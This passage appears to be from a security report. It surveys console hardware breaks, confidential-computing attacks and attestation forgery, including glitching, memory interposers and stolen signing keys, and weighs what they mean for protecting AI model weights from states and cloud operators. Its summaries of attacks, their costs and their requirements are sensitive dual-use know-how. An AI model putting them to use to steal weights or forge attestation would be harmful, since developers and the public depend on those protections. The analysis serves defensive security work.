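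The Xbox One runs games, system functions and hardware drivers in separate virtual machines, and its chip encrypts each machine's memory with a different key, so a flaw in a game should not expose the rest of the console. Harrison and colleagues note that server processors now separate cloud customers in the same way, so the Xbox One was in part an early trial of confidential computing.

In 2024 a researcher published an exploit for a Windows flaw that also worked inside one of these virtual machines. The exploit did not give control of the hypervisor or the security processor, and Microsoft could repair the flaw with an update.

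The security processor's boot ROM was the one piece of critical software that Microsoft could not replace. Microsoft kept it small, at about 19 kilobytes of code, and reviewed it heavily. Microsoft also added random delays to make a glitch harder for an attacker to time, and turned off the debugging connections. The hardware could also detect some of the errors that a glitch causes.

### The break of March 2026

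In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed at the RE//verse conference that he could break this boot ROM by glitching. The attack, which he called Bliss, briefly disturbs the chip's power twice during one start-up. One disturbance disables a memory protection, and the other makes the security processor run data the attacker supplied. Gaasedelen could not see what the chip was doing, so he built instruments to infer it from signals such as its power use.

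Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the success rate of each disturbance at around 1 percent, so both work in the same attempt about once in 10,000 tries. The chance of at least one success is about 63 percent after 10,000 attempts and more than 99 percent after 50,000. Finding the right settings took far longer, up to millions of restarts. Random delays and other defences made each attempt very unlikely to succeed, but the console did not limit how many attempts an automated rig could make.

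The attack takes effect before the console checks any signatures or derives its later keys, so the attacker controls every layer of software and can decrypt the firmware and games. Pure Xbox quoted Gaasedelen as saying, "if we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything." Files decrypted from one console can be read on any other machine, though unmodified consoles will still refuse to run altered copies.

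Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because the boot ROM is part of the silicon (Schneier 2026, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*). The break works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or Xbox One X, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*. Microsoft had said the One X has "glitch protection for physical hardware attacks" (Weston 2018, *Hardening With Hardware*). That may be why the attack fails on it, but nobody has shown that the One X would survive an equally sustained attack designed for it.

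The damage to Microsoft is probably small. TechSpot pointed out that newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One, and few owners will want to solder parts to its circuit board. But someone might turn the attack into an add-on chip that most repair shops could install, which could bring the cost per console well below $600. If so, the Xbox One stayed secure for twelve years mainly because it was hard to attack successfully the first time, whereas Chen's target was about the cost of repeating an attack.

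### The reported leak of PlayStation 5 keys

Around New Year 2026, several outlets reported that someone had published the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys. Outlook Respawn reported the leak as fact and called it one of the worst setbacks in modern console history. Tom's Hardware wrote that the keys had "allegedly" leaked. It relied on a single site, The CyberSec Guru, and had no statement from Sony. TechSpot mentioned several reputable sources but traced the story to the same site.

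If the leaked keys are genuine, they would let hackers decrypt and study the first program that the boot ROM loads, which could help them find a flaw. But the keys would not unlock a console by themselves. Sony could not change the keys in consoles it had already sold, but it would still have other defences. The leak should therefore not count as a break of the PlayStation 5.

At the end of that September, hackers released Relapse, which unlocked consoles on almost every version of the system software, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). Connor (2026) reported in *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked* that it supported versions 7.00 to 13.60 and worked on the PlayStation 5 Pro. On 20 October, Campbell (2026) described a video of an apparent exploit for the newest version in *The latest PlayStation firmware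 may have already been cracked ahead of GTA*. Sony can close software flaws like these with updates. The exploits also don't show that the leaked keys were genuine, since hackers can find such flaws without them.

### How much five consoles can show

| Console | Main defence | Flaw | Time from launch to public break | Could an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Shared key hidden in a chip | Key crossed the circuit board unencrypted; faulty check | About 6 months | No, and the replacement chips failed too |
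| Xbox 360 | Boot ROM in a custom processor; partly encrypted memory | Insecure disc drives; software bug; glitching | About 6 months (drive); about a year (processor) | The bug, yes; glitching required new hardware |
| PlayStation 3 | Signatures made with a key kept at Sony | Repeated random number | About 4 years | Only partly |
| Nintendo Switch | Boot ROM in a ready-made chip | Programming error in the boot ROM | About 14 months | No, only new chips |
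| Xbox One | Trust in the main chip alone; separate, changing keys | Glitching of the boot ROM | A little over 12 years | No |

These times are approximate because people disagree about what counts as a break. Hackers had shown other breaks of the PlayStation 3 and the Switch some months before the ones in the table. In 2019 Chen said nobody had cracked the PlayStation 4 in almost six years on sale, while Kotaku says people considered it jailbroken by 2016. Both may be right, since Chen was talking about breaks that enabled piracy or cheating.

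Five cases are also very few. The average time, counting the Xbox 360's disc drive, is about 3.7 years, and the Xbox One accounts for two thirds of the total. If all five consoles had faced the same constant risk, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average would run from a little under two years to more than eleven. The argument that better engineering helped therefore rests less on these numbers than on the fact that Microsoft's later designs removed specific weaknesses that hackers had used against its earlier ones.

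Looking only at consoles that someone eventually broke makes protection seem weaker than it is. The table leaves out the Xbox One S and One X because they had no known boot ROM break when Gaasedelen gave his talk.

Counting only public breaks has the opposite effect. The Xbox Linux Project kept one attack on the original Xbox secret in case Microsoft fixed a similar one, and for years did not reveal how it had extracted the secrets of the revised chip. Steil described both in 2005, when the Xbox 360 had made them harmless to publish. The project's hobbyists wanted recognition and hoped to help other people run Linux, so they had much more reason to publish than a spy service would have had.

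The time a console spends on sale is also a poor measure of how hard people tried to break it. According to Steil, three groups with different aims attacked the original Xbox: people who wanted to run Linux, people who wanted to run their own programs, and people who wanted to copy games. The Linux users left the PlayStation 2 alone because Sony officially supported Linux on it. On the Xbox, Steil's group found a way in through saved games in January 2003 and offered to keep it secret if Microsoft allowed Linux. Microsoft ignored the offer, and the group published the method in July.

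Sony also let owners install Linux on the PlayStation 3 at first, but removed the option in April 2010. The signing error became public about nine months later, although one hacker had announced a partial break before Sony removed the option.

In 2016 Microsoft gave Xbox One owners a developer mode, which let them install their own programs, including emulators that run games from older machines. Kotaku relays the theory that this removed most people's motive for breaking the console. The PlayStation 4 also sold about twice as many units, so it may have been a more attractive target. But developer mode can't explain why the console held for the more than two years before it arrived, or why pirates didn't break it afterwards, since it didn't let anyone copy games.

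### When the attacker is a state

The same comparison of costs and gains comes out differently for model weights. A state that wants a frontier model has to succeed only once, so N is 1 and the defender needs c + F to exceed what the weights are worth to that state. RAND's figure of $78 million for training GPT-4 is a rough minimum for that value, since a state might pay as much for the finished model. That is 130,000 times Chen's $600, so a design that made ten-game piracy unprofitable could fall far short of making espionage unprofitable, even if it worked as intended.

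The practical drawbacks of the Xbox One break would also matter much less to a state. Microsoft benefits if an attack is too awkward for ordinary owners to repeat, but a state doesn't need anyone else to repeat it. It can employ a team for years, ruin as many chips as it needs to, and practise on its own machines before attacking the one that holds the weights.

A state could also attack the inside of the chip, which Microsoft deliberately left out of its threat model. Harrison and colleagues write that the parts an attacker must manipulate are between a hundred and a million times larger on a circuit board than on a chip, so attacking the chip takes expensive equipment and a lot of reverse engineering. They consider such attacks realistic when the adversary is a state. Private groups have tried them too. According to 3mdeb, Chen described people who bought several Xboxes and removed the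 layers of a chip one by one to find where to drill. It is unclear which Xbox model they were studying. The Xbox One's long survival is weak evidence of how a similar chip would fare against a national laboratory.

Harrison and colleagues still recommend defending the circuit board properly, even against states, because that forces the attacker to go after the chip, which is harder. States also use easy methods when they can. The hardware implants in a leaked American catalogue relied largely on weaknesses that careful design would have removed, such as debugging connections left active. If a server were as well built as the Xbox One, a state might look for an easier way to the weights, perhaps through the developer's staff or internal network.

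An attack like Gaasedelen's would also be hard to carry out unnoticed in a guarded data centre. Someone would have to bring in equipment, open a server and restart it repeatedly, and the developer could investigate after the first few unexplained restarts. The developer mostly loses this advantage when the server is in a customer's building, where the customer controls the cameras and can disconnect the machine from the network.

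## Whether encrypted memory holds against the operator of the machine

Confidential computing is meant to prevent a server's operator from reading the data the server processes. Even an operator who controls the hypervisor and opens the cabinet should find only encrypted data in memory. Researchers have been attacking these protections since 2017, starting with a technology that PCs used to play films.

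### From disc playback to the cloud

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 with its Skylake processors. SGX lets a program set up an enclave, an area of memory that the processor encrypts and closes to all other software, including the operating system. AACS 2, the copy protection on ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, relied on enclaves to keep its keys from the PC's owner. Intel later removed SGX from its desktop chips, officially for market reasons, and PCs with the new chips could no longer play the discs, according to HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022).

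Intel kept SGX on its server chips because cloud customers, like film studios, want to run something on a machine whose owner they don't trust.

Ryan Hurst, a security engineer who spent years working with HSMs, argues that this reuse explains the breaks that followed. In Hurst's account, Intel designed SGX for one machine with one user, and someone who defeated it gained a disc key or a film. On a cloud server, strangers run programs that share the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data), and the operator decides what runs where and when. The strangers and the operator can all look for traces that a protected program leaves in the shared parts. Chip makers can't separate everything without making the processor useless for general work. If Hurst is right, the flaws come from the design, and patches can only fix them one at a time.

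Intel has described SGX differently. A support article last reviewed in January 2022 referred customers to SGX's role in confidential computing, and Intel said it had no plans to drop SGX from its Xeon server chips. HardenedVault likewise thought SGX's main purpose was to establish trust between cloud companies and their customers, which would make the cloud an intended use.

In October 2026 Intel announced that the Diamond Rapids generation of Xeons will be the last with SGX and that it will concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s. It describes the change as adapting to how people use the cloud. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes it as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice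 for hosting companies.

Intel's decision supports Hurst's view that SGX suited the cloud badly, but it doesn't show that the poor fit caused SGX's security failures. As Hurst acknowledges, copy protection already treated the machine's owner as the attacker, so SGX's original job also required it to resist whoever held the hardware. It failed at that job when Batori extracted the AACS 2 keys from it on a PC. Researchers have also broken SEV-SNP and TDX, which AMD and Intel designed for cloud servers.

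The reuse had one clear drawback. Early SGX could protect only 128 megabytes of memory, and the processor checked that everything it read back was up to date. Servers need thousands of times more protected memory, and the designers dropped that check to provide it. Several of the attacks that need physical access exploit the missing check.

### Attacks that need only software

A rogue administrator at a cloud operator, or an intruder in its management software, can attack a protected virtual machine without physical access to the hardware. Researchers developed many of the techniques for this on SGX. Foreshadow (2018) read enclave memory through a flaw in how processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. Plundervolt (2019) used software to lower the processor's voltage until it made errors that revealed keys, which is the same idea as glitching a console but requires no soldering.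 Downfall (2023) read data that other programs had left in the processor's internal storage. Intel issued updates against all three, and the one for Downfall slowed some programs noticeably.

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, described an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP in January 2026. A host that controls the hypervisor can change a protected virtual machine's stack pointer, the register that holds the address of a program's current working data. The host can then make the program misbehave in ways it can exploit, without reading the encrypted memory. The researchers used the attack to recover a private key and get past a password check. AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its maker can update.

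TDXRay, also from 2026, shows that a malicious host can reconstruct users' prompts word for word from an encrypted TDX virtual machine, even when the encryption works perfectly. A language model first splits a prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table, and the part of the table it visits depends on the text. The host can follow these lookups by watching the cache. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the virtual machine can prevent this by following Intel's guidance on side channels. That leaves prevention to whoever writes the software, and an AI developer uses a great deal of software that it didn't write.

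AMD responded in a partly similar way to PowerHooK, an attack that extracts pieces of encryption keys from small variations in a processor's power use, again without physical access. AMD called it another way of exploiting known vulnerabilities and noted that, on SEV-SNP, it requires the host to have access to a power-measurement interface.

Skyfall, an attack on protected virtual machines running on AMD processors, became public in November 2026. When a hypervisor makes such a virtual machine fail to start, the processor leaves part of the machine's saved state in its cache, where the hypervisor can read it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a team from ETH Zurich and Google recovered the contents of registers and a disk-encryption key. The researchers had altered the test machine to pause while the key was exposed, but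 they say a real attacker could succeed without this change. Skyfall can also read ordinary memory, with restrictions. *SKYFALL*, the team's summary, says the attack also exposed AMD's decrypted microcode.

AMD's microcode against Skyfall is dated 12 August, three months before the attack was disclosed, but AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November. Customers then have to wait for their server maker's update. Skyfall also builds on flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025 and had supposedly dealt with. In the thirteen months between that earlier disclosure and the new microcode, a host that knew about the remaining gap could have exploited it on fully updated machines.

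Confidential computing handles software flaws better than other kinds of flaw, because a developer can withhold the key to its weights from any machine that lacks the fix. This doesn't protect weights that someone took before researchers found the flaw.

### Attacks that need a visit to the machine

Encryption stops someone who taps a memory module from reading the data directly. By itself, it does not guarantee that the data are current, a property engineers call freshness. Suppose a program replaces the value A with B, but an attacker makes the memory keep the encrypted form of A. When the processor reads the value back, A decrypts correctly, and the processor does not detect that it is out of date.

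Guaranteeing freshness is expensive. The processor has to know the latest version of every block of memory, but the full record is too big to keep on the chip. If the processor stores it in the same memory, an attacker can restore the old record along with the old data. The usual answer is a tree of records in which each one vouches for several below it, and only the top one stays inside the processor. Say that blocks are 64 bytes and each record covers eight items on the level below. Then 128 megabytes needs a tree of 7 levels and a terabyte needs 12, and in the worst case the processor checks every level each time it reads a block. If each level is an eighth the size of the one below, the tree adds

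1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

to the memory required, or about 14 percent. Microsoft faced a similar trade-off on the Xbox 360 and also left most of the memory with weaker protection.

The BadRAM attack, which AMD acknowledged in December 2024, used memory modules that misreport their size. The processor then treats two addresses as separate when they point to the same memory, so an attacker can use one to overwrite data protected at the other. The equipment cost about $10. AMD supplied a firmware fix, which server makers such as MiTAC Computing distributed as BIOS updates.

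The fix checked the memory while the machine was starting. In 2025 some of the same researchers got around this with Battering RAM, a memory interposer (a device that sits between a memory module and its socket) that behaves normally during start-up and misdirects addresses later. Keysight (2025) put its cost at under $50. The interposer let the researchers read and write anything in SGX enclaves and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. It worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory. DDR5 changed how processors send commands, which made the attack impractical.

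That protection lasted about a year. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer for DDR5 that discards selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The parts cost $159, not counting research and assembly. The attacker has to control the host's software and needs physical access to the machine only once, for a few minutes. Everything else is done remotely. DDRop works against TDX, the server version of SGX, and SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe it as the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it.

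On TDX, the researchers read another virtual machine's private memory. They also switched a virtual machine into a debugging mode that exposes its contents, then restored its original state so the victim would notice nothing unusual. Both results depend on TDX's default setting. An optional stricter setting blocks tampering with other customers' machines, but the attacker can still make a malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. WireTap and TEE.fail, two other interposer attacks, and Fabricked and Mior, which need only software, also matter mainly because they let an attacker forge or steal attestation.

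In March 2026 Mark Ermolov, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies, announced a different kind of physical attack, which had extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. The key decrypts the secret that SGX on each chip depends on. Intel cannot replace the key with an update because it is stored in fuses that the factory sets permanently.

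Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to the machines and used vulnerabilities dating back to 2017. It said the machines lacked current fixes and their makers had not configured them properly. It added that the problem affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and not TDX. Intel planned to update its attestation service for these chips. Nobody has shown the same attack on a current server processor, so it provides little evidence about the servers that hold weights today. It is better evidence of how such chips age, because flaws that Intel had fixed years earlier could still be used to reach a key that Intel can never change.

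| Attack | Product | What the attacker needed | What researchers obtained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Intel SGX | Software on the machine | Enclave memory | Updates |
| Plundervolt, 2019 | Intel SGX | Administrator's control of the host | Keys | Updates restricting voltage changes |
| Downfall, 2023 | Intel SGX | Software on the same processor | Data from other programs | Update that slowed some programs |
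| StackWarp, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | A private key; a way past a password check | New microcode |
| TDXRay, 2026 | Intel TDX | Control of the host | Users' prompts | Guidance for software writers |
| Skyfall, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Register contents; a disk key | New microcode and firmware |
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | An altered memory module, about $10 | A way to overwrite protected memory | Firmware fix |
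| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Host control and a DDR4 interposer, under $50 | Enclave memory; false attestation | Declared out of scope |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Host control and a DDR5 interposer, $159 | On TDX, private memory and false attestation | Coordinated disclosure; interposers already out of scope |
| Gemini Lake root key, 2026 | Intel SGX on one consumer chip family | Physical access; an outdated, badly configured machine | A root key | Updated attestation for affected chips |

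### From broken memory to stolen weights

Most of these attacks recovered keys, passwords or short pieces of data. HyperTheft, published in 2024, recovered the weights of neural networks running inside a CPU's protected area. It did this by watching encrypted memory change, which a host can sometimes do. If the encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled result, the pattern of changes carries information about the data.

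Those networks were tiny compared with a frontier model, whose weights run to terabytes and sit mostly in GPU memory. HyperTheft shows that weights can leak through encrypted memory, but not that anyone could collect a frontier model this way. AMD has an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted memory. An interposer can still read the wires, however, and TEE.fail extracted keys from a machine with the feature enabled, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

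TDXRay's successful attack on prompts doesn't work on weights either. Looking up a word accesses a different memory location for each word, but multiplying by a matrix accesses the same locations in the same order whatever numbers the matrix contains. Someone who sees only which locations the program accesses can learn the model's architecture, and in some models which parts it used for a given token, but not the weights themselves.

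A thief may need only the developer's key, though, rather than the weights in memory. The operator may already have the encrypted file, because the developer encrypts the weights so that it can store them on other people's machines. The key is perhaps 32 bytes long. If a flaw leaked 1,000 bytes a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, the key would take about a thirtieth of a second to leak and a terabyte of weights would take almost 32 years. A flaw that exposes only small secrets, such as the disk key in the Skyfall test, can therefore matter as much as one that exposes all of memory.

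Attacks on CPUs also matter to models that run on GPUs, because the confidential virtual machine on the CPU handles the code and data before they reach the GPU and has the authority to configure it. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a compromise of that virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection as well. Researchers had earlier reconstructed neural networks by watching traffic on the memory and GPU connections of ordinary machines. Encrypting those connections makes this harder, but only if the CPU, which handles one end of the encryption, is itself secure.

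The GPU has a better record so far, partly because outsiders can hardly inspect it. Gu and colleagues did not extract a model from a protected H100. The GPU's memory holds the weights unencrypted, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes opening the sealed package as technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A state could practise on GPUs it had bought, but it would eventually have to open one that was running the model, because the memory loses its contents without power.

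In April 2026 a new attack, GPUBreach, seemed to threaten GPU memory more directly. It uses Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which repeatedly reading some cells disturbs their neighbours and changes the stored bits. Researchers at the University of Toronto used it to corrupt the GPU's records of where data are stored, which let them read or alter anything in its memory. They then took over the whole computer through flaws in NVIDIA's driver, all in under 20 seconds, according to the university's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. They had told NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025. Google paid a bounty, and NVIDIA said it might revise its security guidance.

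GPUBreach demonstrates its attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with ordinary graphics memory soldered around the processor. The H100 uses a different kind of memory, stacked inside the package, and memory types differ in how vulnerable they are to Rowhammer. The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's GPU. That is a serious problem where customers share a card, but a developer serving a frontier model normally has whole servers to itself. Confidential mode adds another obstacle, because the host can't reach most of the GPU's memory.

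This does not prove that data-centre GPUs are immune. The team confirmed the driver flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs, so that part of the attack affects more GPUs than the memory fault does. Error correction, which repairs small numbers of changed bits, is only a partial defence. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that a later attack, GPUThor, defeated it on the same model of card.

No one is publicly known to have taken frontier-scale weights by breaking encrypted memory. When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that attackers had used it outside the laboratory. But confidential computing is still so uncommon that thieves would often not have needed to break it, and some of these attacks leave little for a victim to find. The lack of known thefts is therefore some evidence that criminals, who tend to sell or publish what they steal, have not taken weights this way,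 but it is hardly any evidence that intelligence agencies have not.

### The reply that physical attacks are out of scope

AMD and Intel do not dispute that interposers work. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to Battering RAM, AMD said it would not release a fix because the attack was outside the product's published threat model. AMD repeated this in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), also kept its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

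There is a reasonable case for this. An interposer affects one server, while a flaw in a hypervisor may expose thousands. Data centres also have guards and cameras. Full protection against stale data would use memory and slow performance for every customer, including the many who worry only about hackers.

The case is weaker for weights. A thief needs only one server, so it hardly matters that the attack doesn't scale. The guards may also work for the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could fit an interposer before the server is delivered, and that a government could compel an operator to give it access. A developer whose cloud provider has data centers in several countries has to consider what each of those governments might order.

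DDRop also reduces an advantage that data centres have over living rooms, which is that they can limit physical access to the machine. The attack on the Xbox One took thousands of restarts, but DDRop needs only a technician alone with the server for a few minutes, and technicians routinely open servers to replace failed parts.

Excluding physical attacks is also less natural than the vendors' replies suggest. Access controls can already stop a hypervisor from reading protected memory, so one of the main reasons to encrypt it as well is to protect against someone reading the memory modules or the wires. Gu and colleagues say the threat model for confidential CPUs includes adversaries with physical access to the host. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD described a flaw that required physical access and fell outside its threat model, but fixed it anyway in December 2025 as an extra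 layer of defence. Calling a flaw out of scope means the vendor hasn't promised to protect against it, though the vendor may still fix it when the fix is easy.

Fixing the interposer weakness would be expensive because it requires changing how the processor protects memory. Developers could require Intel's stricter setting now, but that is only a partial fix. A complete one would probably have to wait for new chips, and developers would then have to replace their servers.

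The price of an interposer also understates the cost of developing the attack. Nine researchers worked on DDRop, close to the ten professionals RAND assumes for an OC3 operation, and they already had years of experience with similar attacks. That level of effort is within reach of a well-funded criminal group and far below what a leading state can spend. Repeating the attack takes $159 and someone with access to the rack. In the terms Microsoft used for the Xbox One, the cost of development, F, is moderate, and the cost of each repetition, c, is close to zero, apart from the risk of getting caught.

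Encrypted memory makes it harder for an intruder who controls the host remotely to steal the weights, at least between the discovery of one flaw and the next. But published evidence indicates that current CPUs do not protect the weights from an operator willing to open its own machine, and CPU makers have said they don't intend to provide that protection.

### Devices that respond to tampering

Makers of hardware security modules design against physical attacks, which the processor companies exclude. IBM's 4758, on sale from the late 1990s, had its own processor and memory inside a sealed enclosure. If someone drilled into the case or exposed it to extreme temperatures, the device erased its keys, so an attacker could not probe it at leisure, as hobbyists did with consoles, without risking their loss.

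HSMs can run more than a fixed list of operations. Owners of the 4758 could load their own programs, and a later line from nCipher ran customers' code for signing documents and deriving keys. Hurst considers these devices the ancestors of today's trusted execution environments. The main difference is that an HSM has a visible case that can react to tampering, while a modern protected area is a set of rules inside a general-purpose processor.

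But an HSM has far too little computing power to run a frontier model. It can still guard the model's decryption key, which helps protect the weights while they are in storage. It could even decrypt the weights without releasing the key, but it would then have to pass them in readable form to a server that is open to the usual attacks.

The alternative is to put the server inside the tamper-responding case. The case would need openings for cooling and cables, and every opening would need protection. Technicians could no longer swap a faulty memory module without setting off the alarm. False alarms would be less damaging than when a bank loses its only copy of a key, since the developer could reload the weights from elsewhere, but they would take expensive machines out of service.

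A case like this would protect against interposers if the server left the factory without one, because nobody could fit one later without opening the case. It would not stop Skyfall or StackWarp, which an operator can run without opening it.

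## Whether a remote party can trust a hardware attestation

An attacker who steals the key that signs attestation reports can use it anywhere, whereas breaking memory encryption exposes only the data on one machine. With the signing key, the attacker can run an ordinary computer with no protection and produce signed reports that describe a fully protected one. A key service that relies on those reports will then send that computer the decryption key for a model's weights.

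An attacker could use a signing key stolen from a server that never held the weights. If the key service accepts any genuine chip from a manufacturer, every such chip contains a secret that could unlock the model, including chips that hobbyists buy second-hand. The risk is then similar to that of a secret hidden in a million consoles. If, for example, each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of having its key stolen in a year, at least one key would almost certainly be stolen from a pool of a million accepted chips. The risk would fall to about 5 percent if the service accepted only 500 chips chosen by the developer.

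A forged attestation report gets a thief only the decryption key, so an outsider would also have to steal the encrypted weights and find a way to contact the key service.

### What each link assumes

The manufacturer uses a root key to certify the keys in individual chips, usually through an intermediate key. On AMD's servers, a small security processor inside the CPU measures a virtual machine as it starts and signs a report containing the measurement with the chip's key. Intel adds a step, in which a program signed by Intel holds the chip's certified key and uses it to certify a second key, which signs the reports. Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in the poster *TEE.fail* that SGX and TDX both depend on this one program. The verifier checks the signatures back to the manufacturer's root key and then reads the report's contents.

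| Link | What the verifier has to assume |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's root key | The manufacturer has kept it secret and certifies only genuine chips |
| Chip's key | Nobody has extracted it |
| Measurement | The hardware measured the software that actually started |
| Firmware version | The version in the report is the real one and has no serious flaws |
| Connection | The machine that receives the secret is the one in the report |
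| Expected values | The verifier knows which fingerprints belong to safe software |
| Signature algorithm | Nobody can forge a signature without the key |

A server with GPUs has two of these chains, one for the CPU and one for the GPUs. Census Labs, a security company, tested them together on early Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA H100s, using a separate service to check each chain. The main steps worked as expected. The verifier also has to be sure that both reports come from the same machine.

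### Keys taken from machines in good standing

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed WireTap, an attack on Intel SGX, on 30 September 2025. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they extracted an SGX attestation key with an interposer that only observes memory traffic. The attack required physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

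WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory. On 28 October the team published TEE.fail, which extended the attack to DDR5, and so to TDX and AMD's newest processors, for about the same price. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes, in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about fifteen.

Like HyperTheft, both attacks exploit repeating patterns in a server's encrypted memory. The early consumer version of SGX avoided these patterns by encrypting the same data differently on each write. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to limit the damage from physical attacks, notes that Intel discontinued that version partly because of its performance. It concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption with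 a microcode update.

The team took the key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the highest that Intel's system assigns, so a verifier that required every available fix would still have accepted the machine. The key let them sign SGX and TDX reports on any computer. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level of trust, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain on this technology.

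The closest parallel to a fleet of servers running one model is Secret Network, a blockchain whose validating computers all keep the same master key in SGX enclaves. The WireTap team joined its test network with a forged report and received the shared secret. In TEE.fail, they showed that they could also get the master key without forging anything, by taking a private key directly from one computer's enclave. The whole network was therefore only as secure as its least protected computer. WireTap recommended that such networks restrict who can join as a trusted computer.

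TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. In the applications they tested, the CPU's attestation was supposed to show that the GPU belonged to a protected machine, but they could already forge the CPU's attestation. They then ran an unprotected chatbot interface that still passed NVIDIA's check. A developer whose weights are mostly in GPU memory therefore still depends on the CPU's signing key.

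Intel and AMD repeated that physical attacks are out of scope. Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" secure enclaves are meant to address. Intel listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as the affected DDR5 processors.

### False reports with genuine signatures

An attacker who can make the hardware sign a false attestation doesn't need to steal the chip's key. Researchers have shown this on AMD's SEV-SNP three times since October 2025. Each time, they corrupted the table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory, before the processor had finished setting it up.

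*RMPocalypse*, the earliest of the three, exploited a short gap in the protection of this table to forge attestation values. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) achieved much the same through a different flaw. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware but needs no physical access to the server. AMD's threat model treats both programs as untrusted, so the attack falls within its scope. The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it.

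The fix for Fabricked does not address Mior, a separate flaw that became public in November 2026. The attacker also needs a device such as a graphics card in the server. The Hacker News reports that the researchers made a malicious virtual machine produce reports describing a harmless one. In another test, they read and altered a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They tested one current AMD processor and think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable. AMD's firmware for its security processor is dated 12 August, but the company planned to give server makers the complete platform update only in December. A developer that insisted on the full fix in November might have had few AMD servers to use.

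These attacks spread less easily than a stolen key, because the attacker has to control every machine whose reports it falsifies. But a cloud operator has that control, and anyone who takes over its management systems may gain it too. Schlüter and colleagues tried to analyse Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because the checks are proprietary and undocumented, so the absence of a similar attack on Intel is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer.

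### Machines that should have lost their trust

An attestation report includes the firmware version so the verifier can refuse machines with known flaws. SGX.Fail, a 2022 academic study, found that services relying on SGX kept trusting vulnerable machines. One such service handled playback of ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, and the researchers exposed its keys. Refusing every out-of-date PC would have cut off paying customers whose computer makers had been slow to supply updates. An AI developer has fewer machines to manage, so it can be stricter, but it may have to give up computing power while it waits for a fix.

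Being strict helps only if the version in the report is true. AMD designed SEV-SNP so that old firmware could not pass itself off as new. Each chip contains a secret seed, s, and a one-way function, H, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. In simplified form, firmware version v receives a signing secret

k(v) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(s)

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies H. Version 10 gets the seed after 245 applications and version 11 gets it after 244. Someone who breaks version 11 can apply H once more to get version 10's secret, but someone who breaks version 10 can't work backwards to version 11's. Anyone who has s can calculate all of them.

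In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed s from EPYC Milan, AMD's first server processors with SEV-SNP. They needed control of the host's software and firmware but no physical access. Their attack combines a flaw in the security processor's boot ROM with missing write protection in the chip's permanent memory. Another team extracted such seeds in 2021 by glitching, which required opening the server.

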